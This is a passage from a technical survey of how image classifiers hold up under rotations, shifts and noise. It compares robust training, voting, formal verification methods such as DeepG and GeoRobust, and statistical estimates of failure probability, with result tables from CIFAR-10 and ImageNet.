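Training on the worst setting for each picture should be more effective, but running all 775 transformations at every training step would take far too long, and gradient search doesn't find the worst setting. Engstrom and colleagues therefore used a rough substitute, in which the program draws ten random settings each time a picture comes up in training, runs the network on all ten, and trains only on the one with the highest loss. Training takes about six times as long. The table compares the results and includes a second defence, voting.

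| Training | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, full grid | ImageNet, full grid with voting | CIFAR-10, full grid | CIFAR-10, full grid with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 31.4% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Random shifts and rotations | 66.0% | 32.9% | 44.5% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 52.8% | 56.5% | 69.2% | 77.3% |

Worst-of-ten training raised ImageNet accuracy on the full grid by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unchanged pictures. However, the network still classified 23% of the pictures correctly when unchanged but incorrectly at at least one other grid point.

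Yang and colleagues improved the method by adding a penalty for any difference between the network's output for a picture and its output for the transformed copy. Accuracy on the full grid rose from 71.2% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.4% to 92.7% on house numbers. Drawing 20 settings instead of ten brought little further gain. Surprisingly, replacing the ten random tries with five gradient steps raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 78.9%. Gradient search may help in training because training needs only a steady supply of difficult examples, whereas a test has to find the worst one.

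Networks with built-in guarantees do well only on the transformations that the guarantees cover. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* tested transformers on the worst of 30 shifts of up to 15 pixels, and the predictions of its shift-equivariant versions never changed. Yang and colleagues used the full grid, where rotations go up to only 30°, to test a network that is equivariant to quarter turns. It scored 16.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.5% for an ordinary network. Adding random rotations to the equivariant network's training raised its score to 71.6%.

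### Voting over transformed copies

Voting leaves the trained network unchanged. For each picture, the program makes several copies, randomly shifts each by up to 5% of the picture's size and turns it by up to 15°, then returns the network's most common label. This suits scattered errors. If the tram is tilted by 5°, in the middle of the remaining narrow stretch, the copies will be spread between −10° and 20°. Only about one copy in 30 will fall inside the stretch, and the others will outvote it.

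But a majority vote helps only if the network is right about most of the copies. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 61% of randomly transformed pictures correctly, and voting lowered its accuracy on unchanged pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%. Voting also lowered the ordinary digit network's accuracy on the full grid, from 26.0% to 18.8%. Combining voting with worst-of-ten training gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 81.5% when training used rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to 4 pixels, slightly beyond the tested range.

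Schmidt and Stober replaced the vote with a search for the copy most like the pictures the network was trained on. Their program tries 17 rotations, keeps the most promising ones, and then does the same with changes of size and with slanting. They tested it on pictures turned by any angle, resized and slanted, using networks trained only on ordinary pictures. Accuracy rose from 50% to 89% on digits and from 32% to 66% on traffic signs.

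Choosing the copy with the highest confidence does not work well by itself, because confidence also rises at some wrong angles, as it did for pictures of clothing turned by 90°. Schmidt and Stober therefore smooth the confidence over neighbouring angles and look for a pronounced peak. The search can still give the wrong label, as when a rotated 5 resembles a 9, and it is too slow for many real-time uses such as video.

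## Formal verification: proving one image safe over a continuous range

Formal verification tries to close the gaps between the points of a grid with a mathematical proof. Take a picture x with the correct label y, and let θ be any angle from −10° to 10°. The verifier has to show that, for every other label k,

min over θ of [ score_y(T_θ(x)) − score_k(T_θ(x)) ] > 0

A verifier may prove that the network classifies every rotated copy of x in the range correctly, or it may find a copy that the network gets wrong. Often it does neither. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, tested a six-layer network on handwritten digits under rotations of up to 15°. With a limit of 30 minutes per picture, their program proved 2% of the pictures safe, found an error for 32% and left the other 66% undecided.

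### Listing every possible picture

VeriVis, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the continuous range by running the network on every different picture a transformation can produce. Wang and colleagues explain that there are only finitely many such pictures because pixel coordinates are whole numbers within fixed limits.

If each position in the rotated picture copies the nearest original pixel, a continuous range of angles produces only a finite number of different pictures, because the picture changes only when the nearest pixel changes for some position. For a 32 by 32 pixel picture rotated by up to 10° either way, a rough count gives somewhat more than a thousand different pictures, and a program can test them all.

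With bilinear interpolation, brightness changes smoothly with the angle, so the number of possible pictures is far larger, though still finite because brightness is rounded to 256 levels. Combining transformations multiplies the number, so a thousand rotations and a thousand changes of size could give a million pictures.

### Bounding every pixel

DeepG, published by Balunović and colleagues in 2019, encloses all the pictures produced by a continuous range of rotations in a simpler set, then checks the network on that whole set. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepG builds the set. For one pixel, let p(θ) be its brightness after the image is rotated by θ.

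1. The program computes p(θ) at a sample of angles. It finds the straight line aθ + b that stays at or below all these values and is as close to them as possible on average.
2. It calculates a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between p(θ) and the line can change per degree.
3. It divides the range into short pieces and computes the gap in the middle of each. Elsewhere in a piece, the gap can be smaller by at most L times half the piece's width, so the program lowers the line far enough to allow for this.

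Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 at 0°, 0.5 at 1° and 0.6 at 2°. The best line that stays at or below these three values is 0.2 + 0.2θ. To check the angles in between, the program computes the gap (brightness minus line) at the middle of each 0.2°-wide piece, so every angle is within 0.1° of a computed one. If the gap changes by at most 0.4 per degree, it can be at most 0.04 smaller than the nearest computed gap. If the smallest computed gap is 0.01, the line could therefore be up to 0.03 above the true brightness. The program lowers the line by that amount to 0.17 + 0.2θ, which is a valid lower limit at every angle between 0° and 2°.

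Like DeepG, a grid search computes values at chosen angles, but it doesn't bound the values between them. DeepG can calculate such a bound because rotation and interpolation follow known formulas.

The program finds an upper line for each pixel in the same way. A second program, DeepPoly, then carries the lines through the network, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes. A convolution is a weighted sum, so it turns straight lines into straight lines. ReLU has a corner, so DeepPoly has to enclose it between lines, which makes the bounds looser. If the lowest possible score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the picture may still be safe, because the enclosing set also contains pictures that no rotation can produce.

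Semantify-NN, from Mohapatra and colleagues (2020), adds layers in front of the network that perform the rotation. The angle becomes an input, so existing verifiers can check the combined network like any other. But these verifiers bound each operation in the rotation separately, and the approximation errors accumulate. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), the resulting bounds are often loose or uninformative.

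### Why interval methods collapse

The simplest enclosing set gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value, without recording how they depend on the angle. Suppose a picture turns from 0° to 10°, and a sharp edge makes one pixel fade steadily from 1 to 0 while its neighbour brightens from 0 to 1. The two always add up to 1. Intervals allow each pixel any value between 0 and 1, so the sum could be anything from 0 to 2. If the network's answer changes when the sum exceeds 1.5, the interval method can't prove that the answer stays the same. DeepG's lines for the two pixels, 1 − θ/10 and θ/10, where θ is the angle in degrees, add up to 1 at every angle, which rules out a sum above 1.5.

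The problem grows with the range. A wide rotation can take many pixels through most of their possible brightness values, so the enclosing set includes pictures of quite different objects. Each layer of the network then makes the enclosing set looser.

A verifier can divide the range into smaller pieces and prove each one separately. Cohen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10° either way, using a fast interval method. It certified 6% of the pictures with pieces of 0.002° and 23% with pieces of 0.00002°. Making the pieces another ten times smaller, which gave ten million per picture, did not raise the share. Their own method, Super-DeepG, certified 65% with pieces of 1°.

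### Tighter bounds and faster proofs

Batten and colleagues replaced DeepG's straight lines with bent lines of two segments. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30°, the share of images certified rose from 87.8% to 92.9%. On CIFAR-10 with small rotations and slants, it rose from 54.2% to 66.0%. But straight lines reached 65.0% with the same newer network verifier, so nearly all of the CIFAR-10 improvement came from that verifier.

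Super-DeepG keeps the straight lines but replaces DeepG's slow searches with calculations that a graphics card can perform for all pixels at once. On CIFAR-10, it certified the same 65% of pictures as DeepG, taking 1.9 seconds per picture instead of 2,390. The network classified 74% of the unrotated pictures correctly, which leaves 9% of all pictures correctly classified when upright but not certified.

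Larger pictures remain difficult to certify. Cohen and colleagues also tested a network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The network classified 59% of the unrotated pictures correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5° either way. The method had to split this 10° range into pieces of 0.02°, which meant 500 separate proofs per picture.

### Training for provability

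Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, made interval proofs part of training. At each step, their program picks a random angle θ and a narrow interval around it. It computes the worst-case scores over the interval, meaning the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label. Training then reduces

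κ · loss(scores at θ) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores)

where κ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provability.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way correctly classified 80.5% of the unrotated pictures, and intervals certified 63.2% for rotations of up to 10°. The same interval method reached only 23% in the tests by Cohen and colleagues, so how well interval methods work depends on the network as well as on the range of angles.

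The results were weaker on harder pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, a seven-layer network trained for rotations of up to 5° classified only 26.0% of the unrotated pictures correctly, and 13.1% were certified. The network that Cohen and colleagues tested had no geometric training and did better on both measures, but the two networks were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training reduced accuracy.

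The results were more encouraging for a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera picture, where the proof gives a range of possible angles instead of a label. With ordinary training, the provable range for rotations of up to 2° was 180° wide, too wide to be useful. Provable training narrowed the range to 5.4° and reduced the average steering error from 6.1° to 5.4°.

### Certifying a vote

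Transformation-specific smoothing (Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies a classifier that votes over many randomly changed copies of a picture. Suppose a network labels a picture at all 21 whole-pixel cyclic shifts from −10 to 10, the classifier returns the most common label, and 19 of the 21 labels are correct. If the picture moves by 8 pixels, 13 of the 21 copies are the same as before. Even if the network mislabels all 8 new copies, at least 11 correct votes remain, which is a majority. The classifier's answer therefore stays correct for every whole-pixel cyclic shift of up to 8 pixels.

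Rotations need a more complicated argument, because interpolating twice gives different pixel values from interpolating once. When there are too many possible copies to test, the program estimates the vote from a random sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Yang, Laurel and colleagues object that such a method may wrongly label a region as safe. They add that classifying one picture can take up to 10,000 runs of the network, and that the certificate covers the vote, not a single run. One advantage of smoothing is that it can handle much larger networks. Wang and colleagues quote about 1,200 seconds per ImageNet picture for one type of transformation.

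### Certified shares at 10° and 30°

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Wang and colleagues compiled for rotations in either direction. They ran GeoRobust and the grid search themselves and copied the other figures from earlier papers. The networks and their training differ, so differences in the results can't be attributed to the verification method alone.

| Method | Kind of result | Up to 10° | Up to 30° |
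|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Proof | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Semantify-NN | Proof | 49.4% | Not reported |
| DeepG | Proof | 62.5% | 10.6% |
| Transformation-specific smoothing | High-probability certificate for a vote | 70.6% | 63.6% |
| GeoRobust | Estimate | 74.8% | 66.4% |
| Grid search | Upper limit | 74.8% | 66.4% |

DeepG's share also falls steeply at 30°, so keeping track of the angle does not fully solve the problem. GeoRobust matches the grid search exactly at both ranges. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence of its precision, but the grid search tests only 2,000 angles and could miss failures between them.

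### What GeoRobust means by "verified"

Besides searching box by box for the worst setting, GeoRobust estimates how low the margin could go, where the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest other score:

estimated minimum = m − K̂ · d

Here m is the lowest margin found, d is the distance from the middle of that box to its furthest corner, and K̂ is the steepest slope measured between any two neighbouring test points. If the estimate is above zero, Wang and colleagues count the picture as verified.

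The formula resembles DeepG's third step, but it uses a slope measured between two points, while DeepG uses a calculated limit on the slope. A measured slope is an average over the distance between the points, so it is never steeper than the true maximum and often less steep. The estimate therefore tends to be too optimistic. It also assumes that the box with the lowest margin found contains the true minimum.

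The tram photograph from the discussion of grid search shows how this can go wrong. The classifier's remaining errors on it lie between 4.5° and 5.5°. Suppose the margin is 0.3 at every tested angle, including 4° and 6°. All the measured slopes are then zero, so the estimated minimum is 0.3 and the photograph counts as verified, even though the classifier misclassifies it at 5°. The margin actually falls from 0.3 to zero between 4° and 4.5°, so a proof would have to allow for a slope of at least 0.6 per degree.

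Wang and colleagues prove that the search eventually finds the true minimum margin if the network's output has a finite maximum slope K. After T rounds with n settings, the lowest margin found is within K(T + 1)^(−1/n) of the true minimum, with each setting's range scaled to a length of 1. After 150 rounds, this gap is less than 0.007K for rotation alone, but it can be as large as about 0.29K for rotation, two directions of shift and a change of size combined. Since K is unknown, a tester can't use the theorem to decide when to stop. A "verified" result from GeoRobust is therefore an estimate, although the search is good at finding errors.

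With that qualification, the 2023 ImageNet benchmark, which combined rotations, shifts and changes of size, is still informative. For nine of the 18 classifiers, the table shows the share of images counted as verified and the accuracy that remained after the search.

| Classifier | Unchanged | No error found by search | Counted as verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT, large | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
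| BEiT | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ViT, large, 16-pixel patches | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| XCiT | 76.8% | 40.4% | 20.6% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |

The verified shares of the other nine lay between 19.0% and 46.2%. The search found errors about equally often for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, but the estimate ruled out errors for far fewer pictures with ResNet-50, possibly because the program ran fewer tests on it. It ran about 800 per picture, compared with 1,300 for ResNet-101, which may have left larger boxes. Wang and colleagues conclude that making a network deeper helps more than making it wider, but the evidence is thin because ResNet-152 did slightly worse than ResNet-101.

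Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, used a similar search on large ImageNet models, including vision transformers and networks from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152. Their program searches along a single curve that winds through the whole space of settings, instead of searching over several settings at once. It estimates how fast the margin can change along the curve and refines the estimate as it goes. They call the result "validation" and acknowledge that it could be wrong, although they identify conditions under which it is a proof. They found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks. Cohen and colleagues class the method as unsound because they require an unconditional guarantee.

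### One picture, one network, one transformation

A certificate for one transformation does not cover another that looks similar. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the bent-line method to camera movements. Rolling a camera about its viewing axis rotates the picture. Turning it to the side (yaw) or tilting it up or down (pitch) changes the perspective, stretching some parts of the picture more than others. For movements of up to 5° in one direction, they certified 69% of CIFAR-10 pictures for roll, but only 10% for pitch and 7% for yaw.

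The certified share fell quickly as the range of yaw widened. On handwritten digits, it was 76% for a range of 1°, 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. The share also depended on how the program filled the empty edges. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, it was 34% with black edges and 42% when the program repeated the outermost pixels.

Durand and colleagues also tested a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 1% of the test pictures for rotations of 1° and 16% for camera movements of 10 cm. They see this as a sign that the network is vulnerable in practice. They may be right, but a missing certificate doesn't prove that the network makes an error, because the pixel bounds also include pictures that the camera movement can't produce.

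A deterministic certificate establishes the strictest kind of uniform region. A tester doesn't need to test any more rotated copies of the picture in that region, as long as the real system uses the same network and rotation formula. Retraining the network changes its weights, so it requires a new proof.

Each new picture also needs its own proof. Cohen and colleagues certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, and those proofs apply only to those 65 pictures. The share can serve as a statistical estimate for similar pictures, but a sample of 100 gives it a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Adaptive polyphase sampling, by contrast, gives a guarantee for every picture, but only for whole-pixel cyclic shifts. A car's camera delivers a new picture many times a second, while Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds to certify a picture of just 32 by 32 pixels.

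## Statistical estimation: failure probability under random perturbations compared with worst-case search

A tester who can't prove a picture safe over a whole range of angles can still estimate how often the classifier gets it wrong. For a picture x with the correct label y, the failure probability is

p(x) = Pr[ f(T_θ(x)) ≠ y ]

Here the tester draws the setting θ from a stated distribution, for example all angles from −30° to 30° with equal probability. The retrained classifier misclassifies the tram photograph from the discussion of grid search only between 4.5° and 5.5°. Its failure probability on that photograph is therefore 1/60, or about 1.7%, whereas a worst-case test counts the photograph as a failure.

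In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues proposed failure probability as an alternative to yes-or-no verification. They argue that a network for recognising objects in front of a car will almost certainly make some errors, so its manufacturer needs to know how common they are. Some later work, including the benchmark *PRBench* (2025), uses the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. Like consistency, that measure ignores whether the prediction is correct.

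### Plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate the failure probability p is to draw n settings at random and divide the number of failures by n. The typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the tram, 3,000 draws would produce about 50 failures and an estimate within a few tenths of a percentage point of 1.7%.

If all n draws pass, the tester can calculate an upper limit on p. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 passes without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.001. The classifier could still fail at some angles. If it failed only on a range of angles 0.001° wide, p would be 1 in 60,000, and 3,000 draws would have only a 5% chance of finding a failure.

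Confirming a limit of one in a million takes 3 million passes, and estimating a failure probability of that size to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million runs. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) cites aviation guidance that the most serious failures should occur at most once in a billion operating hours. For a camera that delivers many pictures a second, one failure per billion pictures would be a weaker requirement, but confirming even that by plain sampling would take 3 billion passes for every picture tested.

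### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting, a method from 1951, to estimate much smaller probabilities. It breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. Let s be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label, so the classifier fails when s is 0 or more. If all settings are equally likely, the program works as follows:

1. It draws N settings at random and computes s for each.
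2. It finds the cut-off that the top 10% of the settings reach and discards the rest.
3. It copies the survivors at random until it has N settings again.
4. It moves each copy by many small random steps and rejects any step that would take s below the cut-off. This spreads the copies over the whole region above the cut-off.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with higher and higher cut-offs until at least 10% of the settings are failures.
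6. It multiplies the fractions from all the rounds.

Suppose N is 1,000 and the cut-offs rise through −8, −6, −4.5, −3, −1.8 and −0.7. Each of these six rounds contributes a factor of 0.1. In the seventh round, 300 of the 1,000 settings are failures, so the last factor is 0.3. The estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. With 20 small steps per copy in each round, the program runs the network 121,000 times. Plain sampling would need more than 3 million runs, on average, to find one failure.

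If no setting fails, the cut-off never reaches 0, so the program stops once the running product drops below a chosen limit and reports a failure probability of zero. This result does not prove that the network is safe. The tester can confirm any failure the program finds by running the network on it again.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 questions about this network, and 172 of them had a failing input. Splitting found a failure in all 172 cases, taking about three seconds per question. Plain sampling took about three minutes per question and missed eight of the failures, even with 10 billion draws. Splitting also worked on an image network with about 2 million weights, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common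 enough to compare the two.

The image tests used random changes to individual pixels. Splitting might be harder to use with rotations, because it relies on s rising gradually towards a failure. If s is the same at every angle except in a narrow stretch, the cut-offs can't guide the program towards that stretch. If there are several separate failing stretches, the copies could also gather around one and miss the others.

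### PRoA: stopping when the answer is clear

In *PRoA*, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) applied sampling to rotations, shifts, blur, and changes of size and colour. For each picture, their program keeps drawing settings until it is clear whether the failure probability is below a tolerance, which they set at 5%. It doesn't try to measure very small probabilities.

A tester who stops as soon as the results look good may just have stopped at a lucky moment, so the usual confidence limits don't apply. PRoA uses a wider margin that stays valid whenever the program stops. After n draws, the margin is

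ε = √[ (0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n ]

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. For δ = 0.0001, the margin falls below 5 percentage points after about 3,800 draws, so even a picture that never fails needs that many. A tester who fixed the number of draws in advance would need only 180 passes in a row for the same conclusion.

PRoA counts a perturbation as a pass only if every label's probability changes by less than half the original difference between the top two labels' probabilities. If these are 0.6 and 0.3, the limit is 0.15, so a rotation that raises the top label's probability to 0.8 counts as a failure even though the label hasn't changed. PRoA compares each result with the network's original output rather than the correct label, so it can certify a picture that the network gets wrong every time.

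PRoA's main advantage is that it needs only the network's outputs, so it works on large models. On 500 ImageNet pictures, Zhang and colleagues certified 54% of the pictures under rotation for a 50-layer ResNet and 41% for a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. Under blur, they certified 17% for the ResNet and 30% for the transformer. The rotation tests took about 16 seconds per picture for the ResNet and 50 seconds for the transformer.

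### PROVEN and RoMA

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calculates a limit on the failure probability without drawing samples. It starts from a weighted sum of the pixel values, produced by some verifiers, that never exceeds the classifier's margin over a given wrong label. A worst-case proof has to assume that the noise pushes every pixel in the harmful direction at once, whereas most of the pushes from random noise cancel out.

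The difference between worst-case and random noise is large when an image has many pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that all the weights are equal and that random noise changes each value independently by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The worst possible noise within the same limits then lowers the weighted sum by 96 times the sum's standard deviation under random noise.

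In practice the gain is much smaller, because the formula becomes less accurate as the noise range grows. Weng and colleagues required the label to stay the same under 99.99% of random noise instead of all noise in the range. This let them certify noise up to 78.9% stronger on small networks and up to 32.8% stronger on large ones. The result is a proof about a probability, so it has no sampling error, but it covers only noise added to the pixels.

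RoMA estimates the probability of failure from about a thousand noisy copies of a picture. It records the highest score of any wrong label for each copy and fits a normal curve to these scores. In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. Levy and Katz count an error only if the wrong label scores above 0.6, since a system could warn its operator when confidence is low. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the curve gives a failure probability of about 4%.

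The scores followed a normal curve for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. For the others, RoMA transforms the scores and checks the fit again. It still produced no estimate for 10% to 18% of the pictures, depending on the experiment. Levy and Katz consider the remaining results sound because the scores passed a statistical test. But a thousand samples contain almost no information about events rarer than one in a thousand, so a curve that fits the samples well could still give a badly wrong probability for rare failures.

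### One random try and the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues' grid experiments also included random tries, and these allow a simple check on the idea of an equal failure rate. Their standard ImageNet network classified 63.4% of pictures correctly after one random shift and rotation. If every picture had the same chance of passing, and the tries were independent, the share passing ten tries would be

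0.634¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%

The measured share was 47.8%. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation predicts 0.7%, but the measured share was 20.1%. Failures are therefore concentrated in some pictures, while the classifier gets others right nearly every time.

Part of this is unsurprising, because the ImageNet network misclassified 24% of the pictures before any transformation. Suppose those pictures always fail and the other 76% share one failure rate. Each of the others would then pass a single try with probability 0.634/0.76, or 83%, and about 12% of all pictures would pass all ten tries. That is only a quarter of the measured share, so failure rates must also vary widely among the pictures that the network classifies correctly before transformation.

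The published figures don't determine each picture's failure rate, but one mixture that fits them has 31% of pictures never failing, 22% failing 3% of the time and 46% failing 78% of the time. With this mixture, 10 runs on each of 100 pictures would estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as one run on each of 150 pictures. Trying one setting on each of many pictures is therefore a more efficient way to estimate the average, though finding a rare failure of one particular picture still requires trying many settings on it.

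PRoA's CIFAR-10 results also suggest that failures are unevenly spread across pictures. Under random rotations of up to 35°, a ResNet-18 averaged 76.8% accuracy, and PRoA certified 32% of the pictures at the 5% tolerance. If every picture had failed 23% of the time, PRoA would have certified almost none.

In RoMA's results, the average failure probability was 0.6% for lorries and 2.9% for cats. It also varied between pictures of lorries, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, about seven times the average. This is what one would expect if the classifier almost never fails on most lorry pictures but fails often on a few.

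These results are evidence against using one failure rate for a whole dataset, or even for a category such as "lorries". They don't show whether the rate is the same throughout the region around a single picture. For the tram it isn't, because all the failures lie in one narrow range of angles.

### Random noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) connected random failures with worst-case ones in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They studied Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to each pixel value.

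Suppose first that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the picture. Noise can then cause an error only through the part of it that points straight at the boundary. This part has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels the picture has. A normally distributed number exceeds 2.3 standard deviations 1% of the time, so if 1% of the noisy copies are errors, the boundary is 2.3σ away. For an error rate μ, the distance to the nearest error is

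d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

A typical noisy copy is much further from the original, at a distance of about σ√n, because all n pixel values contribute. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values, this distance is about 388σ. If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, there is therefore an error about 167 times closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy.

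Making random errors much rarer moves the nearest error only a little farther from the image. At an error rate of one in a million, the nearest error is 4.8σ away, and at one in a billion it is 6.0σ away. A network could therefore pass billions of random tests and still have an error very close to the image.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most images, the nearest error they could find was roughly as far away as the formula predicted. In one example, noise made an ImageNet network label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so predictions based on one wrong label can greatly overestimate the distance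 to the nearest error.

They also used a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate μ in Gaussian noise is below one half, a noisy copy has at least a 50% chance of being within a distance of −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) from an error. This distance is measured from the noisy copy, not from the original picture.

The large gap between random and worst-case distances comes from the number of pixel values. The gap disappears for shifts and rotations, which are described by only three numbers. If each number varies with standard deviation σ, a typical draw is about 1.7σ from the original, less than the 2.3σ in the flat-boundary example. This may help explain why ten random tries test shifts and rotations well, while finding the worst pixel noise takes a directed search.

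### Between the average and the worst case

Some researchers consider both extremes unsatisfactory and have proposed measures between them. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a number q to control how much the worst settings count. If L is the loss, their measure for one picture is

( mean of L^q over random settings )^(1/q)

The measure equals the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the highest loss as q grows. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at 99 of 100 settings and 5 at the other. The measure is then about 0.15 for q = 1, 0.51 for q = 2 and 3.2 for q = 10. For large q, it depends almost entirely on rare settings with a high loss, which plain sampling tends to miss. Rice and colleagues therefore use a chain of samples that moves gradually towards settings with higher losses, much as multi-level splitting does.

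A practical drawback of q is that it doesn't translate into an acceptable number of failures. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a tolerance ρ. A picture counts as robust if the network misclassifies it under at most a fraction ρ of the random perturbations. The tram picture is robust at a tolerance of 5% but not at 1%.

They also developed a training method that concentrates on the most damaging share of random perturbations for each picture. The table compares it with standard training and with adversarial training, which uses the worst pixel changes a search can find. All results are for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255.

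| Training | Unchanged | Average over random noise | Pictures failing at most 1% of the time | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The new method did best under random noise and at the 1% tolerance, with almost no loss of accuracy on unchanged pictures, but it gave practically no protection against a directed search. Adversarial training gave much more protection against that search but lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by 10 points.

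Robey and colleagues also analysed a simple problem with two classes and a flat boundary. As the number of pixel values grows, the extra error from requiring robustness shrinks towards zero for any fixed tolerance above zero, but not for a tolerance of exactly zero. This fits Ford and colleagues' result, because only a tolerance of zero requires the network to handle the rare directions in which an error is very close.

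### Which perturbations are likely?

Supporters of probabilistic measures argue that worst-case requirements are too strict when nobody is trying to fool the network. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that some inputs near a picture are much less likely than others, and that a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable. Levy and Katz compare networks to jet engines, which authorities certify even though engines occasionally fail. Manufacturers calculate an engine's mean time between failures and design the aircraft's other safety measures around it.

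This is a reasonable argument for benign settings, but it depends on knowing which perturbations occur and how often. An engine's failure rate is meant to describe the engine in service, while a network's failure probability under uniform noise depends on noise the tester chose. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a known distribution and suggest assuming a standard one when the real one is unknown. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more when a capable attacker chooses the inputs.

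The choice of distribution can greatly change the failure probability. For the tram, it is 1.7% if all angles from −30° to 30° are equally likely. If the camera's tilt follows a normal distribution around 0° with a standard deviation of 2°, the probability is 0.9%. With a standard deviation of 1°, it is about 3 in a million. A worst-case test depends only on which angles the tester includes, and the tram fails it for any range that includes 5°.

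Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tried to remove this dependence. They note that the real distribution is rarely known and that earlier work used uniform or Gaussian noise only as an illustration. Their program searches a large family of noise distributions for the one that causes the most errors, so the tester doesn't have to choose a single distribution.

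One experiment tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16 brightness steps out of 255. Of the pictures that the network classified correctly when unchanged, it still got 97% right under uniform noise. It got 65% right under the most harmful distribution that the search found, in which the noise depended on the picture's correct label, and none right under a strong directed attack. A network's measured reliability can therefore depend heavily on how the changes are chosen, even when their maximum size is fixed.

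The measure is meant to be cautious, but it isn't a guaranteed lower limit. In theory, noise that adapts to each picture should do at least as much damage as noise that doesn't, because it could always ignore the picture. In tests, accuracy was 84% with adaptive noise and 73% with noise that ignored the picture, so the search for adaptive noise must have missed more harmful distributions. The tester also has to decide which distributions to allow. If every distribution is allowed, the measure equals worst-case accuracy.

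*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises a different objection, that a guarantee based on samples puts one probability inside another. A tester can say only that there is a small chance of wrongly concluding that a picture's failure rate is below the tolerance. The paper also questions whether averaging such results over test pictures gives a well-defined probability. For risk assessment, the nesting is inconvenient but manageable, since a larger sample reduces the chance of a wrong conclusion, though it can't correct a distribution that doesn't match the camera's real conditions.

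Newer work still starts from a chosen distribution of perturbations. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses Webb and colleagues' failure probability as the basis for training, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies a similar measure to medical images. A car manufacturer could instead estimate the distribution of camera angles by recording how far the camera tilts on real roads, but it would need separate measurements for fog, dirt and sensor noise.

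## Corruption benchmarks: accuracy under noise, blur, weather and compression

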